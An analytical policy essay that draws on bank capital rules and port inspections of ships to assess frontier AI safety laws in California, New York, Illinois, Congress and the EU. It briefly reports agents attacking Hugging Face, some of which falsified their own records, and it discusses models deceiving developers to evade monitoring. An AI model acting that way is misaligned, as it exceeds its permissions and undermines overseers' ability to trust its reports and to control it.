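A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, mostly shares and retained profits. When loans go bad, the owners lose money before the depositors do, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. But shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so a bank that has to hold more capital must charge borrowers more or accept a lower profit.

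In the mid-1980s American regulators proposed extra capital requirements based on how risky a bank's business was. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, recounts that American banks complained about having to compete with foreign banks that faced no such rule. The regulators took the complaint seriously, and in January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal. The American agencies put off their final decision until more countries joined, because the main competitors came from Japan and the rest of Western Europe. Lichtenstein quotes the banking scholar Richard Dale, who saw "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation" because every country wants sound banks but also wants its own banks to beat the others.

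In this episode, competition made the United States hesitate to raise a standard, though no country lowered one. Such hesitation is harder to spot afterwards than a lowered standard because no law is repealed.

The supervisors settled the matter in the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisory authorities from twelve countries. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel Accord, was meant to make international banks sounder and to reduce "competitive inequality" among them. The Accord set a minimum, so any country could be stricter. It was not a treaty, so each country had to put it into effect through its own laws or supervisors by the end of 1992. The United States and Britain had some leverage over the rest because few large banks could do without access to New York and London.

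### A bank's capital under the Accord

The Accord gives each class of a bank's assets a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent. Loans to the governments of rich countries generally count at 0 percent, loans to those countries' banks at 20, home mortgages at 50 and ordinary company loans at 100. The bank's capital must equal at least 8 percent of the weighted total.

Suppose a bank holds €100 million of German government bonds, €100 million of loans to French banks, €200 million of mortgages and €300 million of company loans. Its risk-weighted assets, in millions, are

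0 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 420.

It needs 8 percent of €420 million, or €33.6 million, and at least half of that must be core capital, which means shares and disclosed reserves.

Now suppose that a rival with the same assets is based in a country that requires only 4 percent. It needs €16.8 million less capital. If shareholders expect a return ten percentage points above what the bank pays on borrowed money, the rival saves about €1.7 million a year, or a quarter of a percentage point on its €700 million of assets. That could be enough to win a large corporate borrower. (Economists dispute the size of this advantage, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return.)

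It is doubtful that the Accord removed such advantages. Japanese banks had captured more than a third of international lending, helped by cheap funding. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that the Accord brought their shareholders a gain of almost 32 percent but had no significant effect on other banks' shareholders. Investors evidently did not expect the new rule to hurt the banks it was partly aimed at. The Accord's definition of capital may have helped Japanese banks, because it let supervisors count 45 percent of a bank's unrealised gains on shares, and Japanese banks owned many shares.

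The coarse weights also distorted lending, and because every country used the same weights, the distortions were the same everywhere. A loan to a solid manufacturer needed as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, though the second could earn more interest. The Cato Institute argues that the Accord encouraged banks to take on more economic risk without a matching increase in capital, and that it made the financial system less stable. A loan to a bank outside the group of rich countries had a weight of 20 percent if it was due within a year and 100 percent if it ran longer. Banks could therefore also save capital by lending for short periods, which leaves a borrower exposed if its lenders all want their money back at once.

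### Letting banks measure their own risks

*Basel II*, the Basel Committee's revised framework of 2004, kept the aim of preventing competitive inequality but let large banks replace the standard risk weights with ones based on their own estimates, if their supervisors approved the models. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year and, under the advanced version, what share of the loan it would lose in a default. A formula turns these numbers into a risk weight, which rises in proportion to the share lost. If two banks agree that a company has a 1 percent chance of defaulting, but one expects to lose 45 percent of the loan in a default and the other 30 percent, the second needs a third less capital for the same loan.

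Banking combines common rules with self-assessment. Countries share a formula and a minimum, but each bank supplies the numbers for the formula and has a financial reason to prefer low ones. Frontier AI developers have even more freedom, since they write their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them.

### The same portfolio, different answers

After the 2008 crisis, investors and analysts questioned whether banks' reported capital ratios were comparable. A bank with low risk weights might have safe customers or optimistic models. To distinguish these explanations, the Basel Committee asked many banks to assess the same risks.

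The largest exercise covered ordinary lending. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. They reported the probability of default only for borrowers they had dealings with, along with the share of the loan they expected to lose if they used the advanced approach, so the answers reflected the estimates they used in practice. Supervisors then visited 12 of the banks to check the results.

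The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky each one was. The Committee calculated how a reported capital ratio of 10 percent would change if each bank replaced its own estimates for these kinds of borrowers with the group's median. The resulting ratios ranged from 7.8 to 11.8 percent, and for 22 of the 32 banks the change was less than one percentage point. These figures assume that the banks were average in the rest of their lending. If they were as strict or lenient there as they were with these borrowers, the differences would be considerably larger.

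Most of the outliers were cautious. Eight banks would have gained more than a percentage point, and only two would have lost that much. If the banks were all shading their estimates downwards, we might expect more outliers on the lenient side. But there are signs that the median itself was too low. For loans to companies and other banks, the banks' own estimates nearly always produced lower weights than the standard ones. The Committee could not say which weights were right, because nobody knew the true level of risk.

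The banks differed most about governments, which rarely default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the share of a loan they would lose in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. With so little data, many banks applied one figure to almost every borrower of a given type, and some banks with outlying estimates told the visiting supervisors that they had adjusted their figures using expert judgement. Some banks also assigned lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region. Banks had these problems despite centuries of records, which AI developers lack.

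The Committee also used confidential supervisory data to examine the actual loan books of more than 100 banks. Up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in what the banks held. The rest, at least a quarter, came from the practices of banks and supervisors, including some that national rules allowed or required.

The two trading exercises looked at securities and other positions whose prices change daily. In the first, in 2012, 15 banks assessed simple portfolios. Supervisors multiplied the results of the banks' models by a safety factor, and some used a larger factor than others. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation to this difference. The banks' own modelling choices were another important source.

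The Basel Committee's second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on trading (December 2013) covers a follow-up exercise with more realistic portfolios and 17 banks from nine countries. For the broadest portfolio, one bank's model implied €6.3 million of capital and another's €19.7 million, more than three times as much for the same positions. Giving every bank the same safety factor left that range unchanged, so most of the disagreement came from the banks themselves. Some of it came from choices such as how many years of price data a model used. When the Committee imposed the same assumptions about the data period and two other technical choices, the variation in one common risk measure fell by about a third.

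The Committee wanted to keep some of the variation. It warned that if all banks modelled risk in the same way, they might all try to sell the same assets at once, which could add to financial instability. It therefore narrowed the range of permitted models and required banks to disclose more about them. The objection to a single AI safety standard is similar.

AI supervisors could run a similar exercise fairly cheaply. They could give several developers' safety teams the same model, or the same file of test results, and ask each team whether the model had crossed a threshold. If the teams ranked a set of models in the same order but set the threshold at different points, as the banks did, an agreed threshold might solve much of the problem. If they could not agree on the order, governments would need better tests before a common threshold would be useful.

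### The floor, and the wait for other countries

The Basel Committee's *Basel III* page says the Committee set a minimum in its December 2017 reforms in response to a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations. According to *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, the total risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its own models may not fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard method.

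Suppose the bank in the earlier example had risk-weighted assets of €420 million under the standard method and €250 million under its own models. Without the floor, it would need €20 million of capital. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to 72.5 percent of €420 million, or €304.5 million, so it must hold about €24.4 million. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, the floor limits the reduction from using models to 27.5 percent.

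Supervisors can apply a floor without proving that a particular model is wrong, which makes it attractive when they know less than the companies they supervise. But a floor also penalises a bank whose customers are unusually safe, and it brings back some of the incentive to lend to riskier customers. It also has to be based on something other than the banks' own numbers. One of the floors in the second trading exercise depended on banks' estimates of default, and it varied more from bank to bank than any of the models it was meant to constrain.

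The floor applies to a bank only after the bank's own country adopts it, and countries began waiting for one another again. In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the final Basel rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. In June the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's new rules on trading risk until the same date, so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage.

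Meanwhile, in March 2026, three American agencies proposed new rules and rescinded a 2023 proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) reports that the new version would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent. The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

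After nearly four decades of common rules, countries still feared moving first. The Americans had waited in 1987 for Europe and Japan to agree, and in 2025 the Europeans held back because of the Americans. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie asks whether an American retreat would end the idea of a level playing field.

The American cut is weaker evidence of a race than the European delays. A government may lower a requirement because it thinks the old one was too strict, or because its banks lobbied well, without looking at what other countries do. In the lending exercise, North American banks generally had higher risk weights than the median, so there may have been some room to lower requirements. The British and European authorities, however, gave foreign competition as a reason for waiting.

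### Choosing a flag

Shipowners can escape a strict country's rules more easily than banks can. A ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it. That country, the flag state, is responsible for ensuring the ship meets international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia without ever sending it there. Registries earn fees from registering ships and can attract owners with low taxes, lighter labour rules and lenient enforcement. Critics call such registries flags of convenience.

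Many flag states have few inspectors and authorise private classification societies to survey ships and issue the certificates. The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society, much as factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay their pollution auditors. An owner who dislikes a survey's result may be able to find a more lenient society. A ship can therefore have both a lenient flag state and a lenient certifier, each of which depends on the owner for income.

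The damage from a shipping accident often occurs outside the country that registered the ship. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled oil along the French coast. France could not make Liberia regulate its ships more strictly, but it could decide how to treat ships that entered French ports.

### How ports responded

A port that inspects ships more strictly than its neighbors may lose traffic to them. Fourteen European countries therefore signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in 1982. Under it, their inspectors apply the same international conventions to all visiting ships, including those registered in countries that never ratified the conventions. The agreement now has 27 active members, including Canada, and similar agreements cover most other regions.

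Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults, which costs the owner money every day. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region. The members share their results through a common database, so an owner cannot hide a ship's bad record by sending it from Antwerp to Rotterdam. The members choose which ships to inspect according to risk, so a ship with a good record, a well-performing flag and a reliable certifier is usually inspected less often.

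The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 60 percent of them, detained ships in 688 cases (4.18 percent), and issued 19 bans.

The annual report also sorts flags into White, Grey and Black lists based on three years of inspections. The members treat a detention rate of 7 percent as the acceptable limit and allow a margin for chance. Panama, for example, had 5,731 inspections, and 7 percent of that is 401 detentions. A flag with that many inspections needs to stay below about 369 detentions to be on the White list, and Panama had 338.

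| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

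Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest open registries, account for more than a third of all inspections, and all three are on the White list. A simple race to the bottom would have put the most popular registries among the worst. Port inspections probably help explain why this didn't happen. An owner who trades with Europe saves time and money by using a flag that attracts fewer inspections, so a registry that wants large fleets has to keep its detention rate down. Registries still compete for owners, but they now do so partly by offering a good inspection record.

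The White list is not very demanding, though. Panama's and Liberia's ships were detained more often than average, yet both countries comfortably qualified for it. The worst registries have also survived by serving owners who care less about detention.

The members also rate the certifiers. Over the three years, inspectors blamed the large Norwegian society DNV for detainable faults in 26 of 18,350 inspections. They blamed a residual group of small societies in 35 of 342, a rate about seventy times as high. Part of the gap must come from the customers, since careful owners probably prefer reputable societies. Still, the large societies' records suggest that auditors can do decent work while their clients pay them, provided that someone independent later checks the same ships and publishes the results. Gujarat's auditors faced no such repeat checks before the trial. Certifiers do not explain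 most of the bad ships, since inspectors connected only 97 of 566 detentions in 2018 to the societies' work, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*.

### Whether the inspections made shipping safer

The effectiveness of port inspections is hard to prove. The Paris members' detention rate was 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, fell to about 3 percent by 2019, and has been close to or above 4 percent since 2022. The Paris MoU regards the recent figures as a possible sign of declining standards. But the rate also rises when inspectors get better at picking out bad ships, so it is a poor measure of safety. The number of flags on the Black list fell from 14 in 2018 to 10 in 2025, which is mildly encouraging.

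Asian and Pacific ports have a similar agreement, the Tokyo MoU, whose members carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the region's accident rate has fallen, and this decline correlates strongly with the detention rate. This is the inspectors' own assessment, and the correlation does not show how much inspections contributed, because ships have also become newer and better equipped in other ways.

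A port can put pressure only on shipowners who want to use it, and a growing number of ships avoid the system. The Paris members report vessels that pass through their coastal waters without calling at a port, so ordinary inspections do not reach them. Others sail under false flags, claiming a registration that does not exist, or carry forged certificates.

### Revesz's case against the race to the bottom

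Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether competition between jurisdictions is usually harmful, as it appears to be in banking and shipping. Richard Revesz, a law professor, disputed the general claim that such competition is harmful in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), which deals with American states and pollution. He argued that states compete for factories much as companies compete for customers, and that nobody assumes competition between companies is destructive. A state that accepts more pollution in return for jobs may be choosing what its residents prefer.

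Suppose a factory would bring a state $10 million a year in wages and taxes, but its pollution would do $12 million of damage there. The state should turn the factory away, and has no reason to regret losing it to a neighbour. If the damage is only $6 million, the state should accept the factory, and both the state and the company gain. As long as the state bears all the damage, competition gives it no reason to set a standard below the one its residents want.

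Revesz also objected that if the federal government fixes one standard, states desperate for factories can compete with something else, such as lower taxes or weaker protection for workers. To stop the race entirely, he argued, the federal government would have to take over nearly everything states do. The 1988 Accord was open to this objection, since it mainly covered the risk that borrowers default and explicitly left taxation alone. A common AI safety standard would similarly leave countries free to compete for developers with cheap electricity or weak liability laws.

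Revesz's argument depends on conditions that often fail. Officials may care more about the next election than about residents' health in twenty years. A few large jurisdictions may also behave strategically, and economists' models of that situation produce standards that are too lax or too strict, depending on the assumptions. Kirsten Engel surveyed state officials for *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (1997) and found that worries about losing industry influenced many states' decisions. Revesz treated pollution that crosses state borders as a separate and better reason for federal rules. If $9 million of the factory's $12 million of damage falls on the state next door, the host state gains $10 million and loses only $3 million, so it accepts the factory even though the total damage exceeds the gain.

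That exception covers both shipping and banking. Liberia collected the registration fees for the *Amoco Cadiz*, but the ship's oil spilled on the coast of Brittany. When a large international bank fails, foreign lenders and depositors share the losses. Revesz's argument therefore casts doubt on the need for common rules on local matters, but it is a poor reason to let each flag state or bank supervisor set its own rules.

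### Vogel and the pull of large markets

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can raise standards. His best-known example is car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and carmakers complied because the state had too many buyers to give up. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level and let California set even stricter limits. Other states could choose between the two standards, and several in the East sought the stricter one.

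Vogel called this the California effect. It works through companies as much as through governments, because a company that has spent money to meet a higher standard may want its competitors to have to do the same. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market had less to fear from strict rules in Europe, and could gain from them if French and Italian rivals were less prepared.

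The effect is strongest for rules about products. California can refuse to register a car that pollutes too much, wherever it was built, but it has much less influence over how the factory treats its workers or whether it pollutes a river. Complying with the rule must also cost companies less than access to the market is worth to them, or they will leave. Strict countries with small markets can set an example, but they cannot expect Vogel's mechanism to work for them.

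### What sets the direction

The two arguments are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Competition tends to lower standards when a company can easily escape a rule without losing its customers, and when people outside the lenient country suffer most of the harm. Changing a ship's flag met both conditions almost perfectly. Competition tends to raise standards when a company has to give up a valuable market to escape a rule. Even a ship that has changed its flag faces pressure to meet higher standards when it wants to unload in Rotterdam.

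Banking lies somewhere in between. A bank cannot easily move its headquarters, but it can lose business to foreign rivals and complain to its government. This led to delay in 1987 and again in 2025. Common minimums helped to overcome the first delay, though the identical-portfolio exercises show how much banks' estimates could still differ under them. A country that adopts the text of a common rule but accepts generous estimates from its banks has not really matched a stricter country.

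Frontier AI has features of all three. A dangerous model could cause harm in any country, so Revesz's exception applies. A developer can serve customers in Europe from a data centre in Texas, so it can move its head office without losing sales. This makes rules based on the developer's location vulnerable for the same reason that flag-state rules were. Rules based on where the developer sells are harder to escape, at least when the market is too large to give up, which is why people ask whether the EU's AI law will spread abroad.

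But by the time a model is inspected at the point of sale, the company has trained it and may have been using it internally for months. Such an inspection would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Only the country that hosts the developer can easily send inspectors into its offices, and for most of the leading companies that country is the United States or China. Once people have copies of a model that anyone can download, they can run it in any country without asking for access to its market, like ships that sail past a coast without calling at a port.

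## Laws that require outside checks in the United States and the European Union

Several leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate their operations there as well as their sales. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no federal framework. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with largely the same text, and a bill in Congress would override all three.

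### What California requires

*SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and most of the duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover much smaller harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's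 files.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

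A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Making these once-voluntary promises enforceable is probably the law's most important effect, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. The law also lets companies loosen a framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

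Companies still choose their own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decide whether to release a model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to hire any.

### Trust, and how much verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's law as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, harm may occur in the meantime. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

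SB 53 does much more to build trust than to verify what companies say. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Employees who work on safety can report serious dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. But the law itself gives neither office a right to test a model, enter a developer's premises or question its staff. Unless an employee comes forward, officials mostly have to compare a company's statements with one another. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

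The careers of the report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. After they finished the report, one author joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI.

### Would California have heard about the Hugging Face breach?

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

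- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the law's provision on deception could apply. Some of the agents experimented with falsifying their own records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but that exclusion probably would not apply because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill.

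California's law therefore probably did not require OpenAI to report the best-known AI safety incident of the year. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Removing the condition that someone has died or been injured would be a simple way to do this.

### New York copied the text and Illinois added an audit

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the act with wording from California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers removed a clause in an earlier version of the bill that required third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

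The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in several ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department can write further rules, a broad power that no agency has under California's law. The department also has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity, so New York may have the more effective regulator although the two laws are so similar.

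Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws that requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its fines match New York's. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

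The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

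These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The law has no provision for repeating part of the auditor's work, and it entitles the state only to the redacted report.

The audit is also narrow. It covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but not whether its thresholds and safeguards are adequate. A company could therefore get a clean report by following a weak framework. Certifiers in the Responsible Care programme had a similarly narrow task, and their work had no discernible effect on pollution.

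The similarity of the three state laws matters more to companies than their differences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. The states created it without a treaty or a federal law, much as Vogel would have predicted for markets too large to abandon. But copying did not always make the laws stricter. Illinois started from much the same text as New York and added an audit requirement, which New York's final law lacks.

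### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, three Republican and three Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill develops one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes that draft as the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of early September.

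The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
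| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

Verifiers would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so a company could not soften a report before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. A developer could no longer leave a finding unanswered, as companies seem to have done with most of the findings that Casper and colleagues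 traced. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The threshold is 0.5 percent, and no existing test can show whether a model's risk is above or below it. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, as banks did about loans to governments.

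The developer would also choose its own verifier. The bill partly compensates for this by letting the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main thing that keeps them careful. That threat is weak if there are only two or three verifiers and the government cannot do without one.

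The bill's definition of a critical safety incident would remove the doubt about a case like Hugging Face, because it includes losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, and any unauthorised access to a model's weights.

### A power to stop, but no licence to release

None of the three state laws lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but that statement mainly covers ownership and contact details.

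The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a fresh finding. Anyone who defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

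A company could release a model without permission, and the government would have to act before the harm occurred and justify its decision. In aircraft certification, by contrast, the manufacturer must satisfy the FAA first. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised bans, but it could leave the government without a remedy for a serious danger that is still months away.

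The prison sentences matter because the ordinary fines are small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If skipping a month of testing were worth $100 million to it, a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if auditors caught every violation. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a violation separately, so the fines for a month could reach $30 million, which is still less than the company would gain.

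### Overriding the states

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI supports the bill. The administration has gone further than the sponsors with an executive order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard."

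The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the federal law, though the US attorney general could take over a case.

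The three laws share most of their definitions and accept much the same documents, which weakens the argument that a federal law is needed to avoid a patchwork. A better argument is that a federal law would have stricter incident reporting and would be the only one to include a power to stop a model and an outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate. It would also concentrate scarce experts in one agency.

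But the bill as drafted has serious flaws in how it overrides state law. It sets no delay for the override, which would presumably take effect on enactment. The federal law would not require developers to publish frameworks or hire auditors for another year, and the government would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client. In the meantime, a developer could have fewer binding duties than it does today.

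The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law, and the states could no longer fill the gap. Both problems would be easy to fix. Congress could let states keep enforcing their laws until the federal duties began, and let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

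Even then, states would lose some of their power to act independently. Other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did because they had kept that power. A state attorney general who can sue only under a federal law, and whose case the federal government can take over, is a weaker safeguard against a federal agency that is captured or slow. Ziosi and colleagues also see California's law as an experiment that can inform federal policy, and it has been running for less than a year.

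### Voluntary testing and Amodei's plan

Federal testing is voluntary for now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examines models for dangers such as help with hacking or weapons. In 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Government testers can use classified knowledge that private evaluators lack, and they do not rely on developers' fees. They still need developers to cooperate, because neither CAISI's agreements nor the White House's testing framework can compel a company to hand over a model or delay its release. An executive order that would have involved a new industry body has stalled.

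Amodei proposed something much stronger in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is about as long as the two to three months between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

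Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry here is mainly that a leading company will help write rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and less that the regulator itself will be captured, as in Boeing's case.

This worry has little support in the case of audits, because Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost at most $600,000, or 0.12 percent of the revenue at which the state laws begin to apply to large developers. A start-up below that level would pay nothing. The worry is stronger for the power to block training, because a company with friends in government could try to have a rival's project stopped. The waiting period could also help whoever is ahead when it begins, although the leader would be the first to have to wait. Although Sacks's objection is therefore a poor reason to reject outside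 audits, it is a good reason to write narrow criteria for blocking training and to let courts review each decision, as the FRONTIER Act would for its emergency orders.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. This applies to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, regardless of its revenue or where its offices are. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

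The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code, signatories write their own framework and decide which levels of risk are acceptable, much as they do in California. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The American laws have no equivalent for harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the Commission a report explaining why its risks are acceptable.

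The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer is exempt if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exception is sensible for minor updates. The second reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but it also means that developers benefit when the shortage continues. In both cases the developer makes the initial judgement, which the Commission can then question.

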